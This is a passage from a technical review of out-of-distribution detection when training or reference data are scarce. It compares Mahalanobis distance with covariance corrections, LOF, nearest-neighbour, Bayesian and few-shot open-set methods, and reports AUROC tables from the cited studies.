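| 5,000 | 57.8 | 59.7 | 9% |
| 2,500 | 100 | 106 | nearly half |

Statisticians met the same problem long before neural networks. Hotelling's T² test, which checks whether two groups have the same mean, also inverts the sample covariance matrix. In *Effect of High Dimension*, Bai and Saranadasa (1996) analysed how such tests lose power when the number of dimensions is large.

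Maciejewski and colleagues simulated unknowns at a distance of 8 units and measured separation as the difference in average distance divided by its standard error. Separation rose from 39 with 5,000 points to 154 with 50,000. Most of that rise came from the test sample, which also grew tenfold. This shrank the standard error and would by itself have raised 39 to about 123. The two results correspond to AUROCs of about 71% and 75%, and even the true covariance would give only 76%. Unknowns this close are hard to detect in 2,000 dimensions however much data is available. At 32 units, the detector separated unknowns well despite the errors in S. A small fitting sample therefore matters most for unknowns at intermediate distances, and when n is not much larger than d.

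### Local Outlier Factor

Maciejewski and colleagues compared Mahalanobis distance with a method that needs no covariance matrix. Local Outlier Factor (LOF) compares how crowded the training data are around a new point and around that point's neighbours:

1. Find the k training points nearest to the new point.
2. Average the distances to them, counting any neighbour that is closer than its own k-th nearest neighbour as if it were that far away. The reciprocal of this average is the local density.
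3. Compute the local density of each neighbour in the same way.
4. Divide the neighbours' average density by the new point's density.

A score near 1 means the point's region is about as dense as its neighbours' regions. If the point's average distance is 6 and its neighbours' is 2, the score is about 3.

The simulation had two familiar classes and an unknown class 8 units from the nearer one. With 1,000 training points per class in 2,000 dimensions, Mahalanobis distance with a shared covariance matrix had an AUROC of about 50%, while LOF stayed above 80%. Subtracting the two class means from the 2,000 training points leaves at most 1,998 independent deviations, too few to determine a covariance matrix in 2,000 dimensions. With 10,000 points per class, Mahalanobis distance performed closer to LOF, whose results were indistinguishable at the two sample sizes.

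The comparison favours LOF because the simulated features are independent and have equal variances, so estimating a covariance matrix only adds noise. In another simulation, with 20,000 training points, the team gave 1,000 of the familiar class's features a correlation of 0.5 and left the unknown class's features uncorrelated. The separation measure rose from 95 to 1,278, which corresponds to an AUROC of nearly 100%. Unknown points often vary in directions that break the correlation, which familiar points hardly ever do. A detector that ignores the covariance would miss much of this difference.

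Detectors without a covariance matrix still depend on the fitting sample, at least through their class means. In *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, Lee and Kang (2026) redrew the fitting set many times with replacement and recorded how much each input's score changed, using a detector based mainly on the distance to the nearest class mean. The standard deviation of an input's score was close to σ/√n_c, where n_c is the number of examples in the class and σ is the spread of that class in the direction of the input. Suppose σ is 1 and an input scores 0.1 above the threshold. The chance that another sample would reverse the decision is about 2% with 400 examples in the class and 16% with 100. Lee and Kang checked the formula on classes of 30 or more examples, so applying it to a class of five is an extrapolation. The formula also covers only how repeatable a decision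 is, and a detector can wrongly accept the same out-of-distribution input every time.

### Repairing the covariance matrix

Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured the effect of the covariance estimate separately, using real features. They trained the language model RoBERTa to recognize the intents (kinds of request) in a dialogue dataset called ROSTD, with five examples per intent. Keeping that model fixed, they varied only the number of points used to estimate the covariance matrix. With the 60 training examples, AUROC was 85.0% and FPR95, here the share of out-of-domain inputs missed, was 75.4%. With about 30,000 points, AUROC was 98.9% and FPR95 was 4.9%. The features learned from five examples per intent were good enough, and most of the loss in detection performance came from estimating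 the covariance matrix from too few points.

No one with five examples per class has 30,000 points to spare, so the practical remedies replace missing data with assumptions:

- **Pooling**, the shared matrix described earlier, assumes that all classes have the same shape.
- **A diagonal matrix** keeps the variance of each feature and sets all correlations to zero. For RoBERTa's 768 features, that leaves 768 numbers to estimate instead of 295,296.
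- **Shrinkage** mixes S with a multiple of the identity matrix: (1 − α)S + α(tr(S)/d)I. This raises the smallest variances, which do the most harm when inverted. Talur and colleagues fixed α at 0.1.

The Ledoit–Wolf method computes α from the data by minimizing the expected squared error of the matrix. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) uses it for anomaly detection, and *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) combines it with pooling. Talur and colleagues found almost no difference between it and the fixed α. These are their AUROC figures, in percent, with five examples per intent:

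| Dataset | Points behind S | Uncorrected | Diagonal | Shrinkage | Maximum softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, merged into 3 intents | 15 | 71.4 | 94.8 | 94.9 | 93.0 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 76.6 | 90.5 | 90.2 | 89.3 |
| ROSTD | 60 | 85.1 | 93.9 | 94.4 | 92.1 |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 94.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 94.1 |

The gain from shrinkage falls from 23.5 points to half a point as the number of training examples rises. It disappears at ten examples per intent on CLINC150, or 1,500 examples in total. With shrinkage, Mahalanobis distance is only one or two points better than the softmax baseline, which needs no fitting.

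CLINC150 also shows the limits of the simulations. It has 750 points and 768 features, close to the ratio at which the simulated detector did no better than chance, yet the uncorrected distance scored 94.3%. Real features depend on one another and differ in variance, so the ratio of points to dimensions is a poor predictor of how much performance drops.

On image classifiers trained on full datasets, Maciejewski and colleagues found no best distance. These are AUROC figures in percent:

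| Detector | CIFAR-10 model, house numbers | CIFAR-10 model, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 model, house numbers | CIFAR-100 model, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate covariance per class | 89.3 | 85.9 | 81.3 | 69.4 |
| Pooled covariance | 91.1 | 78.2 | 81.8 | 65.7 |
| Diagonal covariance | 86.6 | 86.3 | 85.9 | 69.8 |
| Euclidean distance | 93.0 | 87.4 | 75.2 | 73.3 |
| LOF | 93.0 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 73.4 |

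LOF looks like the safest choice here, but it scored 95.9% on random-noise images with the CIFAR-100 model, while all three covariance methods scored 100%.

Pooling reduced the inflation, as expected. For the CIFAR-10 model, it raised the number of images used to estimate the covariance matrix from 5,000 to 50,000, and the gap between training and test distances fell from 40.1 to 8.8 on the team's measure. Euclidean distance, which uses no covariance, had a gap of 8.9, so the remaining gap was probably due to the network having trained on the training images. Although a shared matrix is easier to estimate, it may not match the covariance of any class, and pooling lowered AUROC on CIFAR-100 images from 85.9% to 78.2%.

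Other remedies also rely on an assumption about which directions matter. *COMBOOD* (2026) adds a constant that moves the detector gradually from full Mahalanobis distance to Euclidean distance. A value of 1 worked well across its tests, although cross-validation cannot find the right value. *ReMaD* (2026) treats the directions with the smallest variances as noise and drops them. That should help in cases like the one in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021), where unfamiliar inputs stood out only in the 120 directions with the largest variances. But *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) found an image model whose best detection came mainly from low-variance directions. Telling which case applies requires some knowledge of the unfamiliar inputs.

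*Mahalanobis++* (2025) traces other poor results to the lengths of the feature vectors, which vary far more than a Gaussian model allows. It corrects this mismatch, which more data would not fix, by scaling every vector to the same length.

### Fitting on 1% of ImageNet

Some detectors perform just as well when the fitting sample is a hundred times smaller. Sun and colleagues stored a random 1% of ImageNet's training features for their nearest-neighbour detector and reduced k from 1,000 to 10. Average AUROC was 84.6%, compared with 84.4% when they stored all the features. Mahalanobis distance, fitted to all the training images on the same classifier, scored 55.5%.

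Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report an even stronger result with a score based on diversity. The Vendi Score of a set is roughly the number of different items in it. Ten identical feature vectors have a score of 1, and ten vectors at right angles to one another have a score of 10. The detector measures how much a new input would raise the Vendi Score of each class. For a class with N examples, the increase multiplied by N is approximately

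2 − 2(uᵀh)²/λ

where h is the input's feature vector, scaled to length one, u is the main direction of the class's feature vectors, and λ is the share of their total squared length that lies along u. An input that points the same way as the class adds little diversity. The detector then weights the classes by the probabilities that the classifier assigns to them, and in some configurations subtracts a similar score for the whole dataset.

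The detector had an average AUROC of 88.96% over three networks when fitted to 1% of the ImageNet training data, and 88.59% when fitted to all of it. The difference is smaller than the reported uncertainty of about 0.7 points, so the two results are effectively equal.

Pasarkar and Dieng give two likely reasons. The class probabilities don't depend on the fitting sample, and the detector estimates only one direction and one eigenvalue per class, without inverting a matrix. Their ablations support both. Removing the probability weights lowered AUROC from 89.3% to 85.0% on a ResNet-50, but only by 0.2 points on a vision transformer. Keeping 50 directions per class instead of one changed the results by about 0.1 points, so ignoring the directions that are hardest to estimate has little effect on the results.

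One percent of ImageNet is still a large sample by few-shot standards. It has about 13 images per class but nearly 13,000 in total, over six times the ResNet-50's 2,048 features. By the formula above, even a pooled covariance matrix would inflate squared distances by only about 20%. Results were also worse than average on near-OOD inputs. On SSB-Hard, the hardest of the five test sets, the detector accepted 76% of unfamiliar images at the usual threshold, even when fitted to all the data.

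The classifier had already trained on all 1.2 million images, so its features and class probabilities reflect the full dataset. The 1% sample was used only to estimate where the classes lie. Someone with just 13 images per class must also train or adapt the classifier on those images, and Mahalanobis detection gets worse when the whole training set shrinks.

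## Experiments that shrink the classifier's training set

Raina and Schmah trained digit classifiers on 500, 1,000 and 5,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, with equal numbers of each digit, and tested nine OOD scores on these classifiers. They held out 20% of each set for validation, so the set of 500 left 40 examples per digit for fitting the network. The classifier and the detector are both trained on the same small set, so shrinking it worsens the logits and features as well as anything estimated from them.

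The unfamiliar inputs came from four other datasets: FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), Omniglot (handwritten characters from 50 alphabets), KMNIST (Japanese characters) and notMNIST (letters in many fonts). None of these inputs is a held-out digit, so a detector can succeed partly by recognizing a difference in style.

### From 500 to 5,000 digits

These are the AUROC figures, in percent, for telling digits from clothing. The Bayesian scores average over 500 networks, in a way explained below.

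| Score | 500 digits | 1,000 digits | 5,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, ordinary network | 52.4 | 68.0 | 79.3 |
| Maximum logit, ordinary network | 53.0 | 61.0 | 83.4 |
| Predictive entropy, Bayesian network | 83.1 | 84.6 | 94.2 |
| Maximum logit, Bayesian network | 91.7 | 94.9 | 98.2 |

When trained on 500 digits, the ordinary network classifies 84.2% of new digits correctly, but its softmax entropy is almost useless for detecting clothing as unfamiliar. Even with 5,000 training digits, an entropy threshold that catches 95% of the clothing also flags 71% of the digits. At the same detection rate, a threshold on the Bayesian maximum logit flags 36% of the digits with 500 training digits and 8% with 5,000.

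Not every score improves steadily with more data. On Omniglot, the AUROC of softmax entropy rose from 14.5% with 500 digits to 85.8% with 1,000, then fell to 71.7% with 5,000.

An AUROC of 14.5% means that in about 85% of pairs, the network's output was more certain for the Omniglot character than for the digit. Guessing would give 50%, so the score separates the two groups fairly well, but in the wrong direction. Reversing it would give 85.5%, but a builder who has only digits has no way to know that. The same reversal would lower the AUROC on KMNIST from 66.2% to 33.8%, and on Omniglot it would ruin the detector trained on 1,000 digits.

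Two other scores from the same network suggest what went wrong. The maximum logit had an AUROC of only 5.6% on Omniglot, so the largest logit was nearly always higher for an Omniglot character than for a digit. Nearest-neighbour distance between logit vectors had an AUROC of 99.1%. The Omniglot characters therefore had extreme logits, far from those of any training digit, and softmax entropy and the maximum logit both rate inputs with extreme logits as familiar.

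With 1,000 digits, the largest logit was still higher for the Omniglot character in 72% of pairs, but entropy now ranked most pairs correctly. This can happen if the Omniglot character's second-highest logit is close to its highest, because entropy depends only on the differences between logits. How close those two logits are may have little to do with how much the network has learned about digits. Raina and Schmah do not report the spread over repeated training runs, so the later drop from 85.8% to 71.7% could also be chance.

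### Averaging over many networks

Ordinary training produces one value for each weight in a network. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over the weights instead. The builder chooses a prior distribution p(ω), which describes the weights ω that seem plausible before any training, and Bayes' rule combines it with the training data D:

p(ω | D) ∝ p(D | ω) p(ω)

The result, called the posterior, gives high probability to weights that are plausible under the prior and fit the data. Computing it exactly is infeasible for a neural network, so Raina and Schmah approximated it with a separate Gaussian for each weight and drew 500 sets of weights from these, each set forming a complete network. For the digits, the prior was a mixture of two Gaussians centred on zero, which favours small weights.

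Suppose two of the sampled networks look at a fox, and the known classes are "dog" and "cat". One gives the logits 9 and 4, and the other gives 4 and 9. Each network is 99.3% certain, but they disagree. There are several ways to turn this into a score:

- **Predictive entropy** averages the probabilities over the networks and then takes the entropy. The average is 50% for each class, so the entropy is 0.69, the maximum for two classes. Either network alone has an entropy of 0.04.
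- **Mutual information** is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual networks, or 0.69 − 0.04 = 0.65. It measures only disagreement. If both networks had said 50%, as they might for a blurred picture, predictive entropy would still be 0.69 but mutual information would be zero.
- **Averaged logits** are 6.5 and 6.5 here. The maximum logit therefore drops from 9 to 6.5, whereas it would stay at 9 for a dog on which both networks agreed. Nearest-neighbour distance can use the averaged logits in the same way.

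Averaging over the posterior should help most when data are scarce, because many different networks fit forty examples of each digit equally well. Their predictions should mostly match on new digits, which resemble the training data, but can differ on a shoe because no training example constrained them there. An ordinary network is like one of these networks picked at random, so its confidence about the shoe may be an accident of training. Averaging cancels much of that confidence. As the training set grows, fewer networks fit it, so the posterior narrows and the average becomes more like a single network.

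Raina and Schmah also proposed a score that uses class labels. Let d be the distance from an input's logits to those of its k-th nearest training example, and let d_c be the same distance computed using only examples of class c. The score is d plus the smallest d_c, minus the average of d_c over the other classes. An input gets a high score if it is far from the training data or about equally close to several classes.

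### How much of the gain comes from the Bayesian method

The next table shows the average AUROC over the four unfamiliar datasets, first for the ordinary network and then for the Bayesian one. The last column is for 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and networks pretrained on ImageNet.

| Score | 500 digits | 1,000 digits | 5,000 digits | 5,000 CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 46.8 → 85.8 | 73.3 → 91.8 | 79.4 → 95.6 | 90.5 → 91.2 |
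| Maximum logit | 41.4 → 89.2 | 50.4 → 93.5 | 76.1 → 96.4 | 90.7 → 92.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 86.0 → 84.6 | 85.4 → 86.5 | 92.2 → 92.5 | 81.8 → 81.3 |
| Class-conditional distance | 84.9 → 90.4 | 87.0 → 93.8 | 94.0 → 96.4 | 90.3 → 90.9 |
| Classification accuracy | 84.2 → 92.6 | 88.3 → 95.2 | 97.0 → 97.9 | 86.1 → 88.0 |

For entropy, the Bayesian network's gain in detection falls from 39 points with 500 training digits to 16 with 5,000, which fits the argument about averaging. But the Bayesian network is also the more accurate classifier, by 8.4 points with 500 digits and 0.9 with 5,000, so some of the gain in detection may come from having learned the digits better. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because the 16-point gain remains with 5,000 digits, when the two networks are almost equally accurate.

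The nearest-neighbour row makes the Bayesian advantage look much less general. With 500 digits, plain nearest-neighbour distance on the ordinary network reaches 86.0%, about the same as predictive entropy on the Bayesian network. Changing the score on the same network is therefore enough to gain most of the 39 points. The ordinary network's logits already contained the information needed to separate the two groups, but entropy and the maximum logit did not capture it.

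Raina and Schmah did not compare the Bayesian network with an ordinary ensemble, meaning several networks trained separately from different random starting weights, so it's hard to say how much of the benefit depends on having a prior and a posterior and how much would come from averaging any set of networks. Their Bayesian scores also took 0.03 to 0.12 seconds to compute, compared with 0.002 to 0.03 seconds for the non-Bayesian scores.

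With the pretrained network, the gain shrinks to 0.7 points for entropy and 1.9 for the maximum logit. The prior here was centred on the ImageNet weights, and both the ordinary and the Bayesian network started from them. A plausible explanation is that pretraining had already resolved most of the uncertainty that 5,000 images leave. But the CIFAR-10 experiment also used a different dataset and a much larger network, so the comparison with MNIST can't isolate the effect of pretraining.

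Mutual information averaged an AUROC of only 68.7% on CIFAR-10, although it had stayed within two points of predictive entropy on the digits. Raina and Schmah attribute this to the simpler Gaussian prior used with the pretrained network. If they are right, a Bayesian detector's performance depends on the prior, which the builder has to choose before seeing any unfamiliar input.

Pretraining similarly helps a detector that needs no classifier. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. It compares models trained on growing subsets of normal blood-cell images with one trained on about 90,000 images from PathMNIST, a different medical dataset. The blood-cell models came close to the PathMNIST model only when trained on about 10,000 images. Pretraining on ImageNet photographs gave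 much worse results, so a large pretraining dataset also needed some resemblance to the task.

### Rankings that reverse with a tenth of the data

An earlier experiment suggested that the best detector on a full dataset may not be the best on a small one. In 2021, Tajwar and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), using either all the training images or a tenth of them (500 per class for CIFAR-10 and 50 for CIFAR-100). They paired these three datasets with seven sets of unfamiliar pictures and excluded pairs that shared many classes, leaving 16 pairs.

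They compared Mahalanobis distance with ODIN, a variation on maximum softmax probability that divides the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax. ODIN can also alter the input slightly, but tuning that step takes unfamiliar examples, so Tajwar and colleagues switched it off in the main comparison and fixed T at 1,000. At such a high temperature, exp(zᵢ/T) is close to 1 + zᵢ/T, and for K classes the largest probability is approximately

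(1/K) · [1 + (max z − mean z)/T]

ODIN therefore ranks inputs by how far the largest logit stands above the average logit.

On the full datasets, Mahalanobis distance had the higher AUROC on 12 of the 16 pairs. With a tenth of the data, it was ahead on only 3. These are some of the figures, in percent, each an average of three runs and with the full dataset first:

| Trained on | Unfamiliar inputs | Maximum softmax probability | ODIN | Mahalanobis distance |
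|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.7 → 77.8 | 85.6 → 79.0 | 89.7 → 72.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 95.0 → 60.5 | 95.7 → 55.5 | 95.1 → 89.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes (LSUN) | 82.7 → 66.1 | 84.7 → 68.4 | 86.9 → 50.9 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 95.5 → 92.4 | 95.9 → 93.2 | 96.3 → 92.4 |

Counting wins exaggerates the reversal. ODIN overtook Mahalanobis distance on ten pairs when the training set shrank, but five of those involve the classifier trained on house numbers, where the two scores differed by at most 1.1 points at both sizes. The opposite happened on one pair, a CIFAR-10 classifier tested against house numbers, where ODIN was slightly ahead with all the data and 34 points behind with a tenth of it.

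Tajwar and colleagues attribute the decline of Mahalanobis distance to errors in the covariance matrix, but these probably explain only part of it. Their network has 512 features, and by the Gaussian formula given earlier, estimating the matrix from 5,000 images would inflate squared distances by only about 11%. The features must also have become less useful, since scores that need no covariance matrix got much worse too. An overfitted network may add to the problem by placing the features of its training images closer together than those of new images, so that the matrix describes new images poorly.

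The two toy datasets described earlier show that more data would fix only some failures. In the first, maximum softmax probability fails because the unfamiliar points lie far from the boundary between the classes. More points from the two known classes would not help, because they would barely move that boundary.

On the second dataset, distance to the nearest training point fails because the data is sparse. One familiar class has nine points spaced around a ring, plus six stray points near (−0.8, −0.8), and the other has fifteen points around a second ring. Half of all these points form the test set. Neighbours on the nine-point ring are 1.7 units apart, so a familiar test point there is at least 1.7 units from the nearest training point. The unfamiliar points, around (0, 0), are only about 1.1 units from the stray points, so they score as more familiar. With hundreds of training points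 on each ring, familiar test points would have very close neighbours and the distance score would work.

For small training sets, Tajwar and colleagues proposed a method called Pairwise OOD Detection (POD). It takes M training examples zᵢⱼ of each class i, averages the squared distances from the new input's features to theirs, and uses the smallest class average as the score:

minᵢ (1/M) Σⱼ ‖h(x) − h(zᵢⱼ)‖²

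The average squared distance from an input to a class's M examples equals the squared distance from the input to their mean plus the examples' average squared distance from that mean. POD is therefore close to Euclidean distance from a class mean, with an added penalty for classes that are spread out. It needs no covariance matrix, and a few stray examples affect it less than they affect a nearest-neighbour distance. POD scored 100% on the second toy dataset.

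Tajwar and colleagues used 20 examples per class and found that using fewer usually made detection worse. With a tenth of the training data, POD beat Mahalanobis distance on 10 of the 16 pairs and maximum softmax probability on 13, but it lost to ODIN on 13. Fine-tuning the network to tell whether two pictures belong to the same class usually made POD worse.

### Whether accuracy can stand in for detection

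Someone building a classifier from a small training set can measure its accuracy on in-distribution examples but usually has no out-of-distribution examples for testing detection. Accuracy would be a useful substitute for that test if it predicted detection performance.

In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) trained a small network with three methods on standard benchmarks with held-out classes, and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy and AUROC. They then improved the classifier with longer training, stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full certainty. On Tiny ImageNet, this raised the AUROC of maximum softmax probability from 57.7% to 82.7%. The maximum logit reached 83.0%, better than more elaborate methods designed for the task.

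Their theoretical argument is about calibration. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every p, it is right on a fraction p of the inputs to which it assigns confidence p. With infinite training data, a classifier that minimizes the usual loss is perfectly calibrated. A classifier with a lower test error is presumably closer to that minimum, so its low confidence should be a better warning of errors and new classes. But calibration only concerns familiar inputs, so a classifier of dogs and cats could be perfectly calibrated on dogs and cats and still be 99% certain that a fox is a dog. The argument is also weakest for small training sets, because it assumes infinite data.

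The correlation of 0.95 may also partly reflect differences in difficulty between datasets. Classification and detection are both easy on MNIST and both hard on Tiny ImageNet, so the two would correlate somewhat even if improving a classifier did not improve detection. On ImageNet alone, across many architectures, the correlation was 0.88 for held-out classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99.

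*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 classifiers, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods, using eight out-of-distribution datasets. Average AUROC rose with classifier accuracy up to the standard model's 76.2% (rank correlation 0.38) and fell slightly above that (−0.08). Across all 56 classifiers, the correlation was 0.04.

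The way the most accurate models were trained explains much of the decline in detection. Methods such as MixUp, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, squeeze the features together and narrow the range of the maximum logit, which leaves less separation between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The decline was pronounced for some detectors that depend on unusually strong activations, and absent or negligible for others. In an analysis of variance, the combination of classifier and detector accounted for 21% of the differences in AUROC, far more than either on its own.

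These results show that a more accurate classifier doesn't always detect better, though they don't refute the improvements that Vaze and colleagues obtained on Tiny ImageNet. Low accuracy seems more useful, as a warning of poor detection, but the low-accuracy models of Krumpl and colleagues were mainly trained to resist adversarial attacks. All 56 models had the full ImageNet training set, so the study didn't test models whose accuracy is low because data are scarce.

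In the small-data experiments, the more accurate classifier was not always better at out-of-distribution detection. The Bayesian network trained on 500 digits was less accurate than the ordinary network trained on 5,000 (92.6% against 97.0%), but its average AUROC was higher for both entropy (85.8% against 79.4%) and the maximum logit (89.2% against 76.1%). Tajwar and colleagues trained another CIFAR-10 classifier for between 50 and 500 epochs, or passes through the training data. Accuracy kept improving, but detection of house numbers got worse beyond 200 epochs.

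Lower classifier accuracy can reduce detection performance. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) found in *A noisy elephant in the room* that many detectors are poor at separating unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones that the classifier gets wrong. For maximum softmax probability, Krumpl and colleagues measured an AUROC of 90.7% against correctly classified familiar inputs and 67.7% against misclassified ones. The overall AUROC is the average of these two values weighted by accuracy, so each one-point drop in accuracy lowers it by 0.23 points if the two values stay the same.

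That effect is too small to explain the losses on small training sets. When Tajwar and colleagues cut CIFAR-10 to a tenth of its size, accuracy fell from 95.8% to 82.2%. By this calculation, the average AUROC of maximum softmax probability should have fallen by about 3 points, but it fell by 14. For CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 37.4%, and AUROC fell by 18 points instead of the expected 10 or so. The rates come from ImageNet classifiers and may differ on CIFAR, but the size of the gap suggests that detection also got worse on inputs the classifiers still labeled correctly.

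The link between detection and accuracy also depends on the field and the detector. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) tested brain-computer interfaces that recognize imagined movements and found that task performance predicted detection for all but two of the methods. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) studied image classifiers in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They focused on the geometry of the training features rather than accuracy, measuring properties such as how tightly each class clusters around its mean. These measurements correlated with the ranking of detectors even after controlling for classification performance, and a model based on them chose better shortlists of detectors for a new architecture than any fixed choice did. They did not vary the size of the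 training set, so it is still an open question whether the same measurements work for an overfitted network.

### Random seeds and other confounds

Two classifiers can have the same training set and the same accuracy and still differ enormously in detection. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, trained a ResNet on the full CIFAR-10 dataset ten times, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random choices in training. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.3 points. These are the AUROC figures for house numbers:

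| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Best minus worst seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 85.8% | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Maximum logit | 84.4% | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 78.3% | 6.3 | 23.0 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 76.8% | 14.9 | 50.0 |

Nearest-neighbour distance was the best of seven methods with one random seed and the worst with another. Szyc and colleagues suggest that training fixes the boundaries between classes fairly well but leaves the arrangement of the features around them largely to chance, which would explain why feature-based scores varied more than logit-based ones. Text classifiers behaved differently. A BERT model trained on three news topics, with science and technology held out, had an accuracy of 97.5% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points over eight seeds. The least stable score was maximum softmax probability, which is logit-based,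 and its AUROC had a standard deviation of 11.8 points.

If results for Mahalanobis distance have a standard deviation of 6.3 points between seeds, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard deviation of about 5 points. Several of the comparisons made by Tajwar and colleagues show differences smaller than that, including all those with the classifier trained on house numbers. Larger effects are hard to attribute to seeds, such as the fall from 86.9% to 50.9% on LSUN and the 39-point gap in entropy between the ordinary and Bayesian networks on 500 digits. However, the seed variance of networks trained on as few as 500 digits is unknown and may well be greater than on full datasets.

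The choice of training examples also adds variation. Szyc and colleagues redrew the split between training and test images for a CIFAR-100 classifier, and the maximum logit's AUROC for detecting images of house numbers varied by 23 points between splits. Tajwar and colleagues always took the first tenth of each class and report that using random subsets instead made no significant difference.

Cutting the training set usually changes the training schedule too. Tajwar and colleagues trained for 200 epochs on the full data and for 1,000 on a tenth of it, so the network saw each remaining image five times as often. In their test on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, detection of house numbers declined after 200 epochs. Longer training, rather than missing images, may therefore explain some of the fall in maximum softmax probability from 95.0% to 60.5% on that pair.

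These experiments also shrink the classifier's training data and the detector's reference data together. In the experiments described earlier, Talur et al. and Sun et al. varied only the reference data. Varying the two independently on the same dataset, with several seeds per combination, would show how much of the loss each one causes.

The smallest training sets here, the 500 digits and the tenth of CIFAR-100, both have 50 examples per class. With one to ten examples per class, developers usually adapt a pretrained network rather than train one from scratch.

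## Few-shot tests with pretrained models

These tests use between one and sixteen labelled images per class. When a pretrained network supplies the features, the labelled images may serve only to define the known classes. In that case, the quality of the features depends mostly on the pretraining.

### Classification and rejection in small episodes

Liu, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition using Meta-Learning*, introduced a test that later work has largely kept. Its usual dataset, miniImageNet, has 100 ImageNet classes with 600 images each. Researchers train a network on 64 of the classes, use 16 for validation and keep 20 for testing. The test consists of 600 small tasks called episodes:

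1. Draw ten of the test classes at random, and treat five as known and five as unknown.
2. Give the network one or five labelled images of each known class. These images form the support set.
3. Give it new images of all ten classes, typically 15 per class.
4. Measure classification accuracy on the new images of known classes, and the AUROC for separating them from images of unknown classes.

A 5-shot episode has only 25 labelled images, but the network has already trained on 38,400 images of other classes.

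The standard few-shot classifier is the prototypical network. It averages the features of each class's support images into one point, the prototype, and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest prototype. If dᵢ is the squared distance to prototype i, the probability of class i is exp(−dᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ). Training also uses episodes, each of which draws a few of the training classes at random and adjusts the network so that the features of new images are close to their class's prototype.

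A prototypical network assigns every input to one of its known classes, so *Glocal Energy-based Learning for Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) uses the entropy of the network's probabilities as an OOD score. On miniImageNet, the network's accuracy rises from 64.0% with one shot to 80.1% with five, while its AUROC rises only from 51.8% to 60.4%.

Guessing gives an accuracy of 20% and an AUROC of 50%, so the two scores are easier to compare as shares of the distance from guessing to a perfect score. With five shots, the network covers 75% of that distance for classification but only 21% for detection. Between one and five shots, these shares rise by 20 and 17 percentage points. The extra examples therefore help detection about as much as classification, but detection is already much further behind with one shot.

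The entropy score is part of the problem. Like other softmax scores, it depends only on differences, here between an image's distances to the prototypes, so it does not measure whether the image is far from all of them.

### Adding a way to reject

PEELER, proposed by Liu, Kang and colleagues, prepares the network for unknown classes by adding images from five extra classes to each training episode and training the network to give them high-entropy probabilities. It also replaces Euclidean distance with a Mahalanobis distance that uses a diagonal matrix. Variance cannot be estimated from a single image, so a second network, trained on other classes, predicts the inverse variances from the image. Together the changes raised AUROC from 58.9% to 61.7% with one shot and from 66.0% to 69.9% with five. The new distance alone changed AUROC by half a point or less, while training on extra classes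 added about two points.

SnaTCHer, a 2021 method, changes only the score, not the classifier. It builds on FEAT, a prototypical network with an added transformer that adjusts each prototype based on the others. SnaTCHer replaces a prototype with the new image, runs the altered set through the transformer, and measures how much the result differs from the original set. The difference should be small if the image belongs to a known class.

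SnaTCHer uses FEAT's classifier, so the two have the same accuracy, 67.0% with one shot and 82.0% with five. But SnaTCHer's AUROC is 68.3% with one shot and 77.4% with five, compared with 57.0% and 63.2% for FEAT. In both cases, more than eleven points of FEAT's shortfall in AUROC therefore came from its score rather than a lack of examples.

Song, Zhang and Lin (2022), in *Few-shot Open-set Recognition Using Background as Unknowns*, get a similar improvement from a plain baseline that compares features by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. They then add extra classes for the unknown and train them on the regions of each support image that a class activation map does not mark as evidence for the image's class. The extra classes raised the baseline's AUROC by only one or two points on miniImageNet. On a dataset of bird species, they raised it by 7.5 points with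 one shot and 8.6 with five, though accuracy also rose by about five points.

GEL, the method of Wang and colleagues, applies the energy score to the distances, which preserves their overall level, and also compares small regions of the images. These are the miniImageNet results, in percent, with one shot first and five shots second:

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | 64.0 → 80.1 | 51.8 → 60.4 |
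| FEAT | 67.0 → 82.0 | 57.0 → 63.2 |
| SnaTCHer | 67.0 → 82.0 | 68.3 → 77.4 |
| Cosine baseline | 63.2 → 80.1 | 70.2 → 76.0 |
| Background classes | 67.8 → 83.5 | 71.4 → 78.2 |
| GEL | 68.3 → 83.1 | 73.7 → 82.3 |

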